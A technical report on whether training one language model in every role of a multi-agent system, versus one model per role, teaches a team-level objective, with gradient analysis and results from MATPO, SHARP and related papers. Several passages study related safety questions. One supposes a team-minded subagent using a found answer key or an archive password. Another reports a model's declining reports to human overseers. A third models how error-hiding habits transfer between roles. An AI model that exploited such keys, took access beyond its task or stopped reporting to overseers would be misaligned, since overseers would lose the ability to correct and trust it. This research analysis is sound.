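# One language model in every role or one model per role: does sharing weights teach a team-level objective?

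## What it means to train one model in every role

In a multi-agent system built from language models, several instances of a model work on one task. One instance, the orchestrator, plans the work, assigns parts of it to the others, called subagents, and uses their results. Developers mostly build these systems by writing prompts, but some now also train them by reinforcement learning on the result that all the instances produce together. They have to choose whether to use one set of trained parameters (the "weights") for every role or a separate set for each. The choice might affect the models' behavior as well as cost and accuracy. A model trained as both orchestrator and subagent, with one reward for the whole run, might learn to act for the team's result in a way that separately trained models do not.

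Suppose a user asks which came first, the opening of the Suez Canal or the completion of the first transcontinental railroad in the United States. The orchestrator assigns each event to a separate subagent, which searches for the date. One returns 17 November 1869 for the canal, and the other returns 10 May 1869 for the railroad. The orchestrator compares the dates and answers "the railroad". A grader checks only this final answer, not the searches, and gives the episode a score of 1 because it matches the known answer. *Multi-Agent Tool-Integrated Policy Optimization* (Mo, Li and colleagues, 2025) trains on similar episodes, in which a planner hands search subtasks to workers and the final answer scores 1 if correct and 0 if incorrect.

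Each instance works from a context, which consists of a role prompt, its instructions, and whatever text tools and other instances have sent back. Given a context, the weights determine a probability for every possible next piece of text. This mapping from contexts to probabilities is the policy, written $\pi_\theta(a \mid c)$ for an output $a$, a context $c$ and weights $\theta$. Contexts differ a lot between roles. In the system that Mo and colleagues describe, a worker starts from a worker prompt and its subtask, without the user's original question, so the canal subagent's context may not mention railroads.

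Reinforcement learning changes $\theta$ so that outputs from high-scoring episodes become more probable, and it needs some standard for "high". Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, gets its standard by running the same question several times and comparing the attempts with one another. Attempt $i$, with reward $r_i$, has the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

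If three of eight attempts at the railroad question are right, the mean reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is about 0.48, so each right attempt has an advantage of about +1.29 and each wrong one about −0.77. Training then raises the probability of outputs with a positive advantage and lowers it for outputs with a negative one. If all eight attempts are right or all eight are wrong, their rewards are equal and comparing them gives no training signal.

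With several roles, the simplest method is to score the result of the whole episode and give every output in it the same advantage. In this report, "shared outcome reward" means that single score, which goes to every role unchanged. Suppose that in one failed attempt the railroad subagent returned only "1869", the canal subagent searched flawlessly, and the orchestrator guessed the canal. Training would still make the canal subagent's search less likely, along with every other output in the episode. Over many episodes, good searches should receive higher advantages on average than bad ones, so the method can work, but the signal is noisy. Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, argues, without a proof, that any one decision's contribution gets harder to pick out as the episode grows longer.

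### From roles to models

Nothing so far fixes how many models take part. *UnityMAS-O* (2026), a training framework for multi-agent workflows, makes this an explicit setting. A role in this framework is a node in a workflow. It has a prompt template, an input and output format, some tools and a stopping rule, and it has no weights of its own. A separate mapping

$$\phi: \mathcal{V} \to \mathcal{M}$$

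assigns each role in the set $\mathcal{V}$ to a trainable model in the set $\mathcal{M}$. Under full sharing, $\phi$ sends every role to the same model. Under full separation, each role has a model to itself. Partial sharing covers what lies between: in one of the framework's search workflows, the planning and answering roles share a model, while the search, summary and update roles have one each.

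Systems that use separate models usually assign one to each role rather than one to each instance. If the railroad system has one model for orchestrating and another for searching, both subagents still run on the searching model. Copies of a subagent therefore share weights under either arrangement, and $\phi$ changes only whether they also share weights with the orchestrator.

One example of full sharing is the system in *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026), where a "CEO" instance can hire up to eight specialists. All instances run on the same weights and specialise only through context, and all the text they generate receives one collective advantage. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) also builds its planner and workers from one policy with role prompts, but it credits the agents using Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff.

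*JoMoHa* (2026) trains a separate model for each role but gives both models the same reward. An Engineer model writes the harness, the scaffolding through which another model works, and a Solver model attempts the task using it. Each model learns only from its own outputs, but both receive the Solver's reward on the task, so the Engineer's reward depends entirely on how well the Solver does. Training models on the team's result therefore doesn't require them to share weights.

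Some well-known designs fall outside the comparison. *E³-Orch* (2026), for example, trains only the orchestrator and treats the frozen executors as part of the orchestrator's environment. The executors learn nothing from the team's reward, so their behaviour can't show whether sharing weights matters.

### Separation in degrees

Roles can also share only part of a model, which $\phi$ cannot represent because it maps each role to a whole model. *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) trains a 7-billion-parameter model to translate planning problems from English into a formal language that a solver program can run. The model serves as an Actor that writes the translation, a Judge that predicts whether the solver will accept it, and an Editor that repairs failures using the solver's error messages. All three roles use and train a shared backbone containing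 about 95% of the parameters, and each role also has its own parameters, about 1.67% of the total.

This system trains one backbone on three different objectives, so it does not test team training, in which the roles would share a reward. The Actor receives 1 if the solver accepts the first draft, plus 0.3 times the Judge's score. The Editor receives 1 if the final version succeeds, minus 0.1 per edit. The Judge learns to match the solver's verdict. Results from this system can provide evidence about the effects of sharing a backbone, but they can't settle what those effects are when every role is rewarded for the same outcome.

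Adapters also make the distinction between one shared model and one model per role less clear. An adapter is a small set of trained parameters added to a frozen model. In LoRA, the usual version, the developer freezes a weight matrix $W$, trains two thin matrices $B$ and $A$, and runs the model with $W + BA$. At rank 64 (the width of the thin matrices), a 2,048-by-2,048 matrix with 4.2 million parameters gets an adapter with about 262,000.

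*When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?* (Zeng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares one adapter for all roles with one adapter per type of role. Both versions use the same frozen base model, train on eight full episodes per problem, and give every role the episode's outcome reward. This is close to the ideal comparison, since the reward rule and the workflow stay the same while the assignment of adapters to roles changes. But the "isolated" policies, which have one adapter per type of role, are separate only in what training adds. In both versions, all roles share whatever the base model had already learned about teamwork, such as that a research assistant's note contributes to someone else's larger report.

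If a subagent with its own adapter favours the team's result, the habit may come from the base model, and the only way to find out is to run the same test on the base model before training. If the two arrangements behave alike with adapters, they could still differ when all parameters are trained. Two full models that start from the same checkpoint begin with the same habits, but training can then move them apart in every parameter.

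### Three things "team-level objective" could mean

The claim that a model "learns a team-level objective" could mean that training maximises a team-level quantity, that the model learns a joint strategy within the trained workflow, or that it learns a disposition it carries into new settings. Each meaning needs different evidence, and it's easy to mistake evidence for one as evidence for another.

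As a claim about the quantity that training maximises, the matter is nearly trivial. *UnityMAS-O* gives the general objective as

$$\max_{\Theta} \; \mathbb{E}\left[R(\tau)\right],$$

where $\tau$ is an episode, $R$ its reward, and $\Theta$ the weights of however many models there are. The mapping decides how many models $\Theta$ covers. If every role gets the same outcome reward, $R$ is the team's score under full sharing and under full separation alike. The evidence for this is the training code, and no behavioural experiment could add much to it. In this sense shared weights contribute nothing that the shared reward hadn't already supplied.

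Reading the code takes some care. *Scheming AIs* (2023) uses the term "incentivized episode" for the span of time over which training actively pressures a model to optimise, and warns that a surface description of the training may not reveal that span. The canal subagent's work ends when it returns a date, but under a shared outcome reward its incentivised episode lasts until the orchestrator's final answer, because that answer sets the subagent's advantage. If the developers had graded only the date, the episode would have ended when the subagent returned it. The code may also contain extra reward terms. Zarov and colleagues penalise malformed tool calls and organisations that hire fewer specialists than their budget allows, so even their collective reward isn't purely a score for the task.

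A joint strategy is a pattern of behaviour in which each role's policy works only because of what the other roles have learned. Zeng and colleagues report one in a workflow where a generator answers mathematics problems and an evaluator can send an answer back. The evaluator learned to return attempts that had run out of space before finishing. The generator learned to finish an attempt mainly when its answer was likely to be right, and otherwise to complete the work on a later turn. Running out of space is normally a failure, but it was tolerable here because the evaluator had learned to respond to it.

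To show that roles have learned a joint strategy, an experimenter has to separate the trained partners, for instance by pairing one with an untrained partner or by putting a model that was trained alone into the same workflow. Zeng and colleagues ran the second test and found that single-agent training does not produce the strategy. Their generator and evaluator learned it with separate adapters, so a joint strategy doesn't require shared trained weights.

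A model can learn to coordinate across roles without anything one would call concern for the team. An evaluator could follow a local rule such as "send back whatever stops mid-sentence" without representing the final score. A strategy that fits one set of partners closely may also carry over to others worse than a plain skill would. For example, a generator that has learned to leave hard problems unfinished, because that evaluator sends them back, loses points in a workflow with no evaluator.

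The strongest claim is that the model has a disposition to act for the team's result in any role, including in situations that training did not cover. Suppose the railroad subagent, whose instructions mention only the railroad, comes across the other subagent's note in a shared folder and sees a wrong date for the canal. A subagent with a narrow objective would just return the railroad date, while one with a team-level objective might also correct the note, which would probably be welcome. But if it found the grader's answer key or a password to a better archive in the folder, the same disposition would give it a reason to use those too.

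Earlier work offers an argument for keeping subagents narrow. In *MONA* (2025), an agent trained with "myopic" optimisation considers only the reward for its next action and ignores the value of what happens later. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) suggested that myopic agents might be less prone to some failures of reward design, since those failures can take several steps to yield reward, and that such agents could serve as building blocks in more capable training schemes. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) also allows that myopic systems can perform sub-tasks, but adds that reinforcement learning over many sequential steps seems likely to produce non-myopic systems by default. Under this approach, each subagent in a large project would do only its own assignment, and an overseer could check the assignments one by one.

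Rewarding each subagent only for its own assignment requires someone to grade each assignment. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* identifies this as a drawback of myopia, since the user must decide which action deserves credit. Mo and colleagues run into the same difficulty with their search workers, whose subtasks have no answer to check against. A shared outcome reward avoids this grading by rewarding each subagent for events beyond its assignment, whether or not the roles share weights. Full sharing might have a further effect, because the subagent runs on the same weights that learned to orchestrate, and only a prompt and a context keep the roles apart.

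Accuracy on the training workflow can't show whether this produces a disposition, because a narrow subagent and a team-minded one may score the same there. The tests have to come from outside training and put the subagent's assignment in conflict with the team's result. Zarov and colleagues tested successive checkpoints of their model outside the training tasks. Refusal of harmful actions stayed near-universal, while reporting to human overseers declined in two of three scenarios. This is the right kind of evidence for a claim about dispositions, but they acknowledge that their experiments do not isolate the cause of the decline. Every agent in their organisations runs on the same weights, so the decline could come from the shared weights, the shared reward or something else in the training. Separating these causes would require training a second system from the same base model, with the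 same workflow and reward but separate weights for each role, and testing it in the same scenarios.

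## How one model is trained as both planner and worker

Mo and colleagues' Multi-Agent Tool-Integrated Policy Optimization (MATPO) uses the same weights for one orchestrator and one type of subagent, about as few roles as a jointly trained team can have.

### One episode

The orchestrator is prompted to write a numbered plan, work through it step by step, and use one tool per message. Its only tool takes a description of a subtask and returns a result. That tool calls the subagent, which has its own prompt and different tools for searching the web and reading pages.

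For the railroad question, the orchestrator might call its tool with "find the date on which the Suez Canal opened". The training software then starts a second rollout inside the orchestrator's rollout. A rollout is the text one instance generates, together with the tool responses it reads. The same weights run with the subagent's prompt, and the subagent searches and reads repeatedly. At the end, the software prompts it to stop using tools and answer from a summary of everything it did. The orchestrator receives this answer as a user message, and either sets another subtask or gives its final answer. If the orchestrator takes $T$ turns, the episode contains its own rollout and $T-1$ subagent rollouts.

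Without the closing summary, a subagent's output could end in a tool call instead of an answer, and test accuracy was lower. Mo and colleagues also found cases in which the orchestrator identified a problem in a subagent's answer, but then dropped the objection and kept searching in the wrong direction. They suspect that the user-message format makes the model defer to its subagent as it would to a user.

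MATPO's formal definition leaves the user's question out of the subagent's context, but the full version in the experiments puts a recap of the question in the subagent's prompt. Mo and colleagues credit the recap with a substantial gain, though the versions they compare differ in other settings too. The recap also makes the subagent's behaviour harder to interpret, because a subagent given this recap can serve the overall goal just by following its prompt. Its helpful behaviour therefore needn't reflect anything learned in training.

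### How the reward reaches the subagent's text

Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, checks the final answer against the known one. The reward in the experiments is

$$r = 0.9 \cdot \text{acc} + 0.1 \cdot \text{fmt},$$

where acc is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and fmt is the rate of successful tool calls, with the orchestrator's rate and the subagents' average rate each counting for half. The reward reaches the subagent's text because that text is part of the episode, whose probability depends on the weights. To raise the expected reward, training follows the gradient

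$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r(\tau)\, \nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(\tau) \right].$$

The probability $P_\theta(\tau)$ of an episode is a product of the probabilities of everything the model wrote and everything the tools returned. The logarithm turns this product into a sum. The search engine's responses don't depend on $\theta$ once the query is fixed, so their terms vanish and leave

$$\nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(\tau) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid c_t) \; + \; \sum_{t=1}^{T-1} \sum_{j} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a^t_j \mid c^t_j).$$

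Here $a_t$ is the orchestrator's output on turn $t$, $a^t_j$ is the subagent's $j$-th output on subtask $t$, and each $c$ is the context for that output. The reward multiplies both sums, so a correct answer reinforces the search for the canal's date as well as the final comparison of dates, without any estimate of how much the search helped.

In practice, MATPO replaces the raw reward with the episode's GRPO advantage, which the software copies to all the subagent rollouts in that episode. The paper is inconsistent about how rewards are normalised. Its equations and implementation description show normalisation across episodes, but one sentence describes normalisation across all rollouts, with each subagent's rollout counted separately. Suppose one episode succeeds (reward 1) with one subagent and another fails (reward 0) with five. Normalising across the two episodes gives advantages of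 +1 and −1. Normalising across all eight rollouts, including the two planner rollouts, lowers the mean reward to 0.25 and gives advantages of about +1.73 and −0.58. Episodes with many subagents would then weigh more heavily in the average that each reward is compared with.

Finally, the software puts the orchestrator's and subagents' rollouts into one batch and updates the weights once. It masks the prompts, the question and the tool responses, so the model trains only on text it wrote. A subagent's answer appears in the batch twice, as the subagent's output and as a tool response that the orchestrator read, but only the subagent's output contributes to the update. GRPO's clipping limits how far the update can shift the probability of any output. In the next batch, both roles run on the updated weights.

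### Results against a single agent

Mo and colleagues used MATPO to train Qwen3-14B-base, a 14-billion-parameter model, on a filtered part of MuSiQue, a set of questions that each require several facts. As a baseline, they trained the same model to work alone, using GRPO and the same questions. They tested both on GAIA-text (103 text-only questions for general assistants), WebWalkerQA (questions that require navigating websites) and FRAMES (questions that require finding and combining sources). MATPO scored higher than the baseline on all three: 42.60% against 32.16% on GAIA-text, 33.00% against 30.14% on WebWalkerQA, and 63.64% against 56.22% on FRAMES.

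The relative gains are about 32%, 9% and 13%, which average to the 18.38% that the paper reports. The average gain is 6.9 percentage points, most of it from GAIA-text, where the gap is about 11 questions. The single agent also got worse on GAIA-text and FRAMES after training step 120, while MATPO kept improving. Mo and colleagues attribute this to missing or noisy search results, which a team can make up for by launching more subtasks. That explanation would apply equally to a team with separate weights, because it concerns the team's structure.

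*Who Deserves the Reward?* later tested MATPO on the smaller Qwen3-8B. MATPO again beat a single agent trained with GRPO on GAIA-text (31.65 against 27.97) and FRAMES (37.10 against 30.20), but the two tied at 7.47 on WebWalkerQA. The average relative gain across the three benchmarks was about 12%. So the advantage over a single agent seems real, but it depends on the model and the task.

### Different rewards for the same weights

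Several later systems keep one policy for all roles but change how the reward reaches each of them. *Visual Para-Thinker++* (2026), a system for answering questions about images, objects to giving every role the same advantage because a wrong final answer then "poisons every Worker", including those whose observations were sound. Its orchestrator divides an image among four subagents, either by giving each a quarter or by having each scan the whole image in a different order. A summary agent reads their reasoning and answers. The orchestrator and the summary agent learn from the outcome advantage alone, while subagent $i$ learns from

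$$A_{\text{out}} + 0.5\, A^{(i)}_{\text{worker}},$$

where the extra term reflects whether the subagent's own answer agreed with the majority of subagents.

This reduces the penalty but doesn't remove it. If the outcome advantage is −0.77 and a subagent whose work was sound has a local advantage of +1, its total is −0.27, so training still makes that work less likely. The paper also acknowledges that majority agreement is a poor check when most subagents make the same mistake.

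On V\*, a visual search benchmark, the system scored 80.0, while the same 3-billion-parameter model trained alone with GRPO scored 70.4. The paper's evidence that the new advantages themselves help is weak. In one comparison, it reports that they add 4.3 points on a counting benchmark even without the subagents' local reward. But by the paper's own equation, every token should then receive the outcome advantage, so training with and without the new advantages should be identical.

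SHARP, the method in *Who Deserves the Reward?*, instead estimates what each subagent contributed. It masks one subagent's work in a finished episode and checks whether the final answer is still correct. Subagent $m$ receives

$$\alpha R_{\text{acc}}(\tau) + \beta\left[R_{\text{acc}}(\tau) - R_{\text{acc}}(\tau^{\setminus m})\right] + \gamma R^{\text{tool}}_m,$$

where $\tau^{\setminus m}$ is the episode without that subagent's work and the last term rewards valid tool calls. If the orchestrator answers the railroad question correctly but would get it wrong without the canal search, the middle bracket is 1 for the canal subagent. If the answer would be right either way, it is 0. The orchestrator's credit is a scaled average of its subagents' positive credits. SHARP then normalises each role's reward separately.

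With Qwen3-8B, SHARP averaged 32.56 over four benchmarks, against 30.81 for MATPO and 27.89 for the single agent. On MuSiQue, adding this credit raised accuracy from 47.00 to 47.60 when only the orchestrator received it, to 48.00 when only the subagents did, and to 50.76 when both did. Even after this training, only 12.96% of subagents had positive credit and 4.40% had negative credit. Removing any one of the others, more than four in five, left the score unchanged. Some of these may still have been useful, because when two subagents find the same fact, removing just one of them changes nothing. Still, a shared outcome reward often seems to reward or penalize subagents for results they did not affect.

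Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *WideSeek-R1*, keep the shared outcome reward, as Avalon-M1 does. Their system fills in large tables from the web, and one 4-billion-parameter model serves as both the orchestrator and up to ten parallel subagents per turn. They average the loss within each agent's text and then across agents, so that an episode doesn't gain influence just by launching more subagents. They chose a single reward partly because more complex credit assignment might invite reward hacking, but they concede that the shared reward can't distinguish bad orchestration from a subagent's mistake. As a partial workaround, when the final answer has a valid format, the software drops any rollout that exceeded its length or turn limits, so a subagent that failed this way gets no credit for the team's success.

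In Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Agent Optimization*, the roles are less fixed, since any instance can launch further copies of the model on subtasks, and those copies can do the same. One policy runs at every level, but each instance's reward comes mainly from its own assignment:

$$R(X) = s(X) + \lambda \cdot (\text{average success of the subtasks it delegated}),$$

where $s(X)$ measures success on assignment $X$. In two of their three benchmarks $\lambda$ is zero, so a subagent that solves its subtask receives full reward even if the team fails. This system therefore has shared weights without a shared outcome reward.

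Gandhi and colleagues also tried rewarding every subagent for the top-level result instead of its own subtask. On crafting puzzles modelled on Minecraft, this solved 79% of the test tasks, against 89% with local rewards. The shared reward therefore made the team less successful, at least where software could check each subtask exactly. Their other benchmarks, on long documents and web research, needed a language model to judge the subtasks. Local rewards also went wrong when the orchestrator earned a bonus for the number of successful subtasks rather than the success rate. It learned to launch many easy, unnecessary subtasks, and its success rate collapsed.

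*Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (2026) builds on this method and reports evidence that decomposing a task, solving it and evaluating the result each need their own training signal within a single shared policy. If this holds more widely, training a model in one role is not enough to teach it the others, even when all the roles use the same weights.

### What a single-agent baseline leaves open

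MATPO, SHARP, WideSeek-R1, Recursive Agent Optimization and *Visual Para-Thinker++* all beat a trained single agent, but none of these papers compares its shared model with a version that has role-specific weights and the same reward. Mo and colleagues come closest by writing out the objective for separate models. They say they are interested in whether a model benefits from experience in several roles, but they study only the shared version, which needs one inference engine instead of one for the orchestrator and another for each subagent model.

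A single agent differs from a team in much more than its weights. It has one context, which fills up with search results, and it usually does less work. In Xu and colleagues' tests, the trained single agent averaged 7 turns per task and the trained team 91. In Gandhi and colleagues' crafting tasks, a larger context narrowed the gap between the single agent and the recursive team from 71 points to 23. With an 8,000-token limit, the single agent solved 24% of tasks and the team 95%. With room for the whole task, they solved 73% and 96%.

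Two of the papers report scores for a single agent and a team before and after training. The scores before training help show how much of the team's lead comes from its structure. The trained team in the last row of the table below is MATPO.

| Test | Single agent, untrained | Team, untrained | Single agent, trained | Team, trained | Team's lead before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideSearch, share of table cells correct (F1), Xu and colleagues | 20.1 | 31.2 | 28.1 | 40.0 | 11.1 → 11.9 |
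| Seven question-answering sets, Xu and colleagues | 48.3 | 51.3 | 57.0 | 59.0 | 3.0 → 2.0 |
| Four search benchmarks, *Who Deserves the Reward?* | 24.8 | 26.3 | 27.9 | 30.8 | 1.6 → 2.9 |

On WideSearch, the team was already 11.1 points ahead before any training, so nearly all of its final lead could come from dividing the work. On the question-answering sets, its lead shrank during training. MATPO's lead grew by 1.3 points, which joint training may explain. But shared weights were not tested separately from the shared reward, so the same growth might have appeared with a separate model for each role.

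Xu and colleagues also compared teams that used the trained model as the orchestrator, as the subagents, in both roles or in neither. Training helped in either role, and the team did best with the trained model in both. The researchers interpret this as synergy and as evidence that joint optimisation is necessary. The result shows that one set of weights learned to do both jobs better. But two models, each trained separately to do one job better, could produce the same pattern, and the test did not include such a pair.

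M-GRPO, which Zhang describes as a hierarchical decomposition of GRPO for teams of language models, trains separate models for the leader and the subagents. Comparing its scores with MATPO's would isolate the effect of sharing weights only if the two systems were otherwise identical. Gandhi and colleagues note that Kimi K2.5 avoids joint training by freezing its subagents at an older checkpoint.

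## What shared weights change in the training gradient

MATPO adds the orchestrator's part of the gradient to the subagents' part and applies the total to one set of weights. A system with role-specific weights can compute the same two parts, but it applies each to a different model. The effect of sharing therefore depends on how the two parts interact when they change the same weights.

### Two gradients of one reward

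Let $J(\theta_o, \theta_w)$ be the expected team reward when the orchestrator runs on weights $\theta_o$ and the subagents run on weights $\theta_w$ (the $w$ is for "worker", another name for a subagent). This function has two partial gradients:

$$g_o = \frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta_o}, \qquad g_w = \frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta_w}.$$

The gradient $g_w$ measures how the team's reward would change if the subagents' weights changed a little and the orchestrator stayed the same. The gradient $g_o$ does the same for the orchestrator's weights. Training estimates each gradient from that role's own outputs, as in MATPO's two sums. Under a shared outcome reward, it multiplies both by the same advantage.

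With role-specific weights and step size $\eta$, each model follows its own partial gradient:

$$\theta_o \leftarrow \theta_o + \eta\, g_o, \qquad \theta_w \leftarrow \theta_w + \eta\, g_w.$$

A shared model has one set of weights $\theta$ in both positions, so its expected reward is $J(\theta, \theta)$. By the chain rule, the gradient of that is the sum of the partial gradients, both taken at $\theta_o = \theta_w = \theta$:

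$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\,(g_o + g_w).$$

Both arrangements optimize the same $J$. $g_w$ appears in both, so a subagent with its own weights already learns from how its work affects the team's final answer. With shared weights, $g_o$ also updates the weights that the subagent runs on. But $g_o$ measures the effect of what the orchestrator wrote, so it adds no information about how a subagent can help the team.

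The two arrangements can still learn at different speeds. For a small step, the team's reward rises by about

$$\eta\left(|g_o|^2 + |g_w|^2\right) \text{ with separate weights}, \qquad \eta\left(|g_o|^2 + |g_w|^2 + 2\, g_o \cdot g_w\right) \text{ with shared weights.}$$

The extra term is positive when similar changes to the weights improve both roles, and negative when the roles need opposite changes. Take a model with a single weight. If $g_o = 0.3$ and $g_w = 0.2$, the gain is $0.13\eta$ with separate weights and $0.25\eta$ with shared ones. If $g_w$ is $-0.2$ instead, the separate models still gain $0.13\eta$, but the shared model gains only $0.01\eta$. At $g_w = -0.3$ the two parts cancel and the shared model stops learning, though each separate model could still improve. (Common optimisers rescale the steps, so these ratios don't translate directly into training time.)

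Training software also rarely uses the plain sum. It averages the loss over tokens, outputs or agents, which multiplies each role's part by some factor. This factor only changes the length of a model's steps when each role has its own weights, but it can change the direction of the update when roles share them. Suppose $g_o = 1$ and $g_w = -2$. The sum is $-1$, so the team's reward rises if the weight falls. If the averaging triples the orchestrator's part, the update becomes $3 - 2 = +1$, which raises the weight and lowers the reward. With shared weights, each role's share of the gradient is therefore a setting that can determine whether the team's reward rises or falls. Zeng and colleagues measured shares far from equal in language-model workflows.

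All of this assumes small steps. With large ones, separate models that update at the same time can make the team worse even though each update would have helped on its own. *Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kuba, Chen and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a game in which two agents each draw a number from a bell curve and the team's reward is the product of the numbers. Each agent learns the mean of its own curve. The means start at $-0.25$ and $0.25$, so the expected reward is about $-0.06$. Raising the negative mean would improve the expected reward if the other mean stayed fixed, and so would lowering the positive one. But if both move by 1, the most the paper's update limit allows, the means become $0.75$ and $-0.75$ and the expected reward falls to about $-0.56$.

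Kuba and colleagues avoid this clash by updating the agents in turn. Once the first mean is at $0.75$, the second agent does better by raising its mean to $1.25$, which gives an expected reward of about $0.94$. Shared weights would also avoid the clash. With one mean $\mu$ for both agents, the expected reward is $\mu^2$, which is never negative. So sharing can help a team coordinate simply because it rules out some bad combinations of policies.

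### Shared weights with a separate reward for each role

Now suppose that the orchestrator and the subagents have different rewards, with expected values $J_o(\theta_o, \theta_w)$ and $J_w(\theta_o, \theta_w)$. Each role's reward can depend on both roles' behaviour. The usual training method multiplies each role's text by that role's own advantage, so a shared model's update is

$$\frac{\partial J_o}{\partial \theta_o} + \frac{\partial J_w}{\partial \theta_w}.$$

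If the goal were the team's total reward, $J_o + J_w$, the gradient for a shared model would have four terms:

$$\frac{\partial J_o}{\partial \theta_o} + \frac{\partial J_o}{\partial \theta_w} + \frac{\partial J_w}{\partial \theta_o} + \frac{\partial J_w}{\partial \theta_w}.$$

The update lacks the two middle terms, which represent each role's effect on the other role's reward. Sharing weights between the roles doesn't add them. For each of the four possible arrangements, the table shows what changes the weights a subagent runs on.

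| | One reward for the team | A separate reward for each role |
|---|---|---|
| Role-specific weights | $\partial J / \partial \theta_w$ | $\partial J_w / \partial \theta_w$ |
| Shared weights | $\partial J / \partial \theta_w + \partial J / \partial \theta_o$ | $\partial J_w / \partial \theta_w + \partial J_o / \partial \theta_o$ |

Suppose the canal subagent finds two sources that disagree about the date. If it warns the orchestrator, its own reward falls by 0.1, because its grader rewards short answers, but the orchestrator's expected reward rises by 0.5. If each role has a separate reward, training makes the warning less likely, because the gradient for the subagent's text is weighted only by the loss of 0.1. If the reward is the team's total, the warning raises the expected reward by 0.4, so training makes it more likely. Both results hold whether or not the two roles share weights,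 so sharing weights does not by itself create a team objective. Gandhi and colleagues' recursive agents fall in the lower right cell in two of their benchmarks, where a subagent's reward depends only on its own subtask.

Many systems mix the two kinds of reward. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Retrieval-Augmented Generation through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, train one 8-billion-parameter Llama model to play three roles in a system that answers questions from documents. A query rewriter splits the question into sub-questions, a fixed search tool finds documents for each, a selector picks the useful ones, and a generator writes the answer. All three roles receive the F1 score of the final answer, which measures its overlap with the known answer. Each role can also receive a penalty of its own:

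- The query rewriter loses 0.5 if it writes more than four sub-questions.
- The selector loses 1 if it repeats a document or breaks the output format.
- The generator loses 0.5 if its answer is too long.

Suppose the final answer has an F1 score of 0.6, but the rewriter wrote five sub-questions and the generator wrote too much. After penalties, the rewriter and the generator each receive a reward of 0.1, while the selector receives 0.6. The generator may have written too much because the selector passed on too many documents, but the generator's penalty doesn't lower the selector's reward. The shared weights therefore receive the full team gradient for the F1 score, but for each penalty they receive only the gradient from the penalized role's text. This probably differs little from a pure team reward, because the penalties are usually zero.

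Chen and colleagues say they use a shared reward to align the modules' goals with the quality of the answer, and share weights to reduce computation.

### How training one role changes another

Shared weights do have an effect of their own, because training on one role's text can change what the model does in another role. A small model shows how this works. Suppose that an instance has made an error and can either report it or stay silent. Let the log-odds of reporting be

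$$\ell_{\text{role}} = s + d_{\text{role}},$$

where $s$ is a parameter that all roles use and $d_{\text{role}}$ depends on the role prompt. The probability of reporting is $1/(1 + e^{-\ell})$. All parameters start at 0, so both roles report half the time.

Now suppose the orchestrator reports an error in an episode that goes well, and training updates the model on the orchestrator's text alone. The log-probability of reporting has a slope of $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$ with respect to both $s$ and $d_o$. With an advantage of 1 and a step size of 1, the update adds 0.5 to each. The orchestrator's log-odds rise to 1.0, so its probability of reporting rises from 0.50 to 0.73. The subagent's log-odds rise to 0.5, so its probability rises from 0.50 to 0.62, even though the update used none of its text. With separate weights, the subagent's probability would stay at 0.50.

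Bad habits transfer in the same way. If the orchestrator had stayed silent and the episode had still gone well, the update would have subtracted 0.5 from both $s$ and $d_o$, and the subagent's probability of reporting would have fallen to 0.38. A habit of padding answers or trusting the first search result would also carry over. The transfer does not depend on a team reward, since the arithmetic would be identical if the orchestrator's advantage came from a reward that only it received.

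A language model has no parameter labelled $s$. Whether a lesson transfers depends on how much the two contexts rely on the same weights. An update $\Delta\theta$ from the orchestrator's text changes the subagent's log-odds by approximately

$$\Delta \ell_w \approx \Delta\theta \cdot \nabla_\theta\, \ell_w.$$

In the small model, this product is half as large for the subagent as for the orchestrator, because $s$ is one of two parameters that moved. In a real model, the product could be close to zero, for example if the role prompts make the model process its input very differently. It could also be negative, in which case training the orchestrator to report errors would make the subagent less likely to report them.

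Later training on the subagent's own text can undo the transfer. Suppose the subagent, whose probability of reporting an error is now 0.62, reports one in an episode with an advantage of $-1$. The update lowers both $s$ and $d_w$ by about 0.38. The subagent's probability of reporting falls to 0.44, and the orchestrator's falls from 0.73 to 0.65. If training continues, $d_o$ and $d_w$ can account for the difference between the roles, and each role can learn the behavior that is rewarded in its own episodes. Transfer should therefore matter most in situations that only one role encountered during training.

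### When sharing rules out the best strategy

Sharing weights also restricts the strategies that a team can learn. Since a shared model uses the same $\theta$ in both positions, the best value of $J(\theta, \theta)$ can't exceed the best value of $J(\theta_o, \theta_w)$, and it can be far lower. Kuba and colleagues prove this with a game for an even number $n$ of agents. Each agent picks 0 or 1 without seeing the others' choices. The team scores 1 if the first half all pick 0 and the second half all pick 1, or the reverse, and 0 otherwise.

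Agents with separate policies can score 1 every time, since each can learn its own fixed choice. In the shared version, all agents use one policy and nothing in their input distinguishes them, so each picks 0 with the same probability $p$. The expected reward is

$$J(p) = 2\, p^{n/2} (1-p)^{n/2}.$$

This is highest at $p = 1/2$, where it equals $2/2^n$, so two agents reach at most half of the optimum and eight reach at most $2/256$, less than 1%.

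With $n = 2$ and separate probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, the slopes of the expected reward are $1 - 2p_2$ for the first agent and $1 - 2p_1$ for the second. If sampling noise moves the agents from 0.5 to 0.6 and 0.4, these slopes are $+0.2$ and $-0.2$, so training pushes the agents further apart until one always picks 0 and the other always picks 1. A shared policy at 0.6 instead has a slope of $-0.4$, which pushes it back to 0.5, a coin flip and the best it can do.

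The success rate falls sharply with $n$ partly because only two particular splits score. If any even split counted, eight agents flipping fair coins would succeed in 70 of 256 cases, or about 27%. The shared policy has no way to determine which half an agent belongs to.

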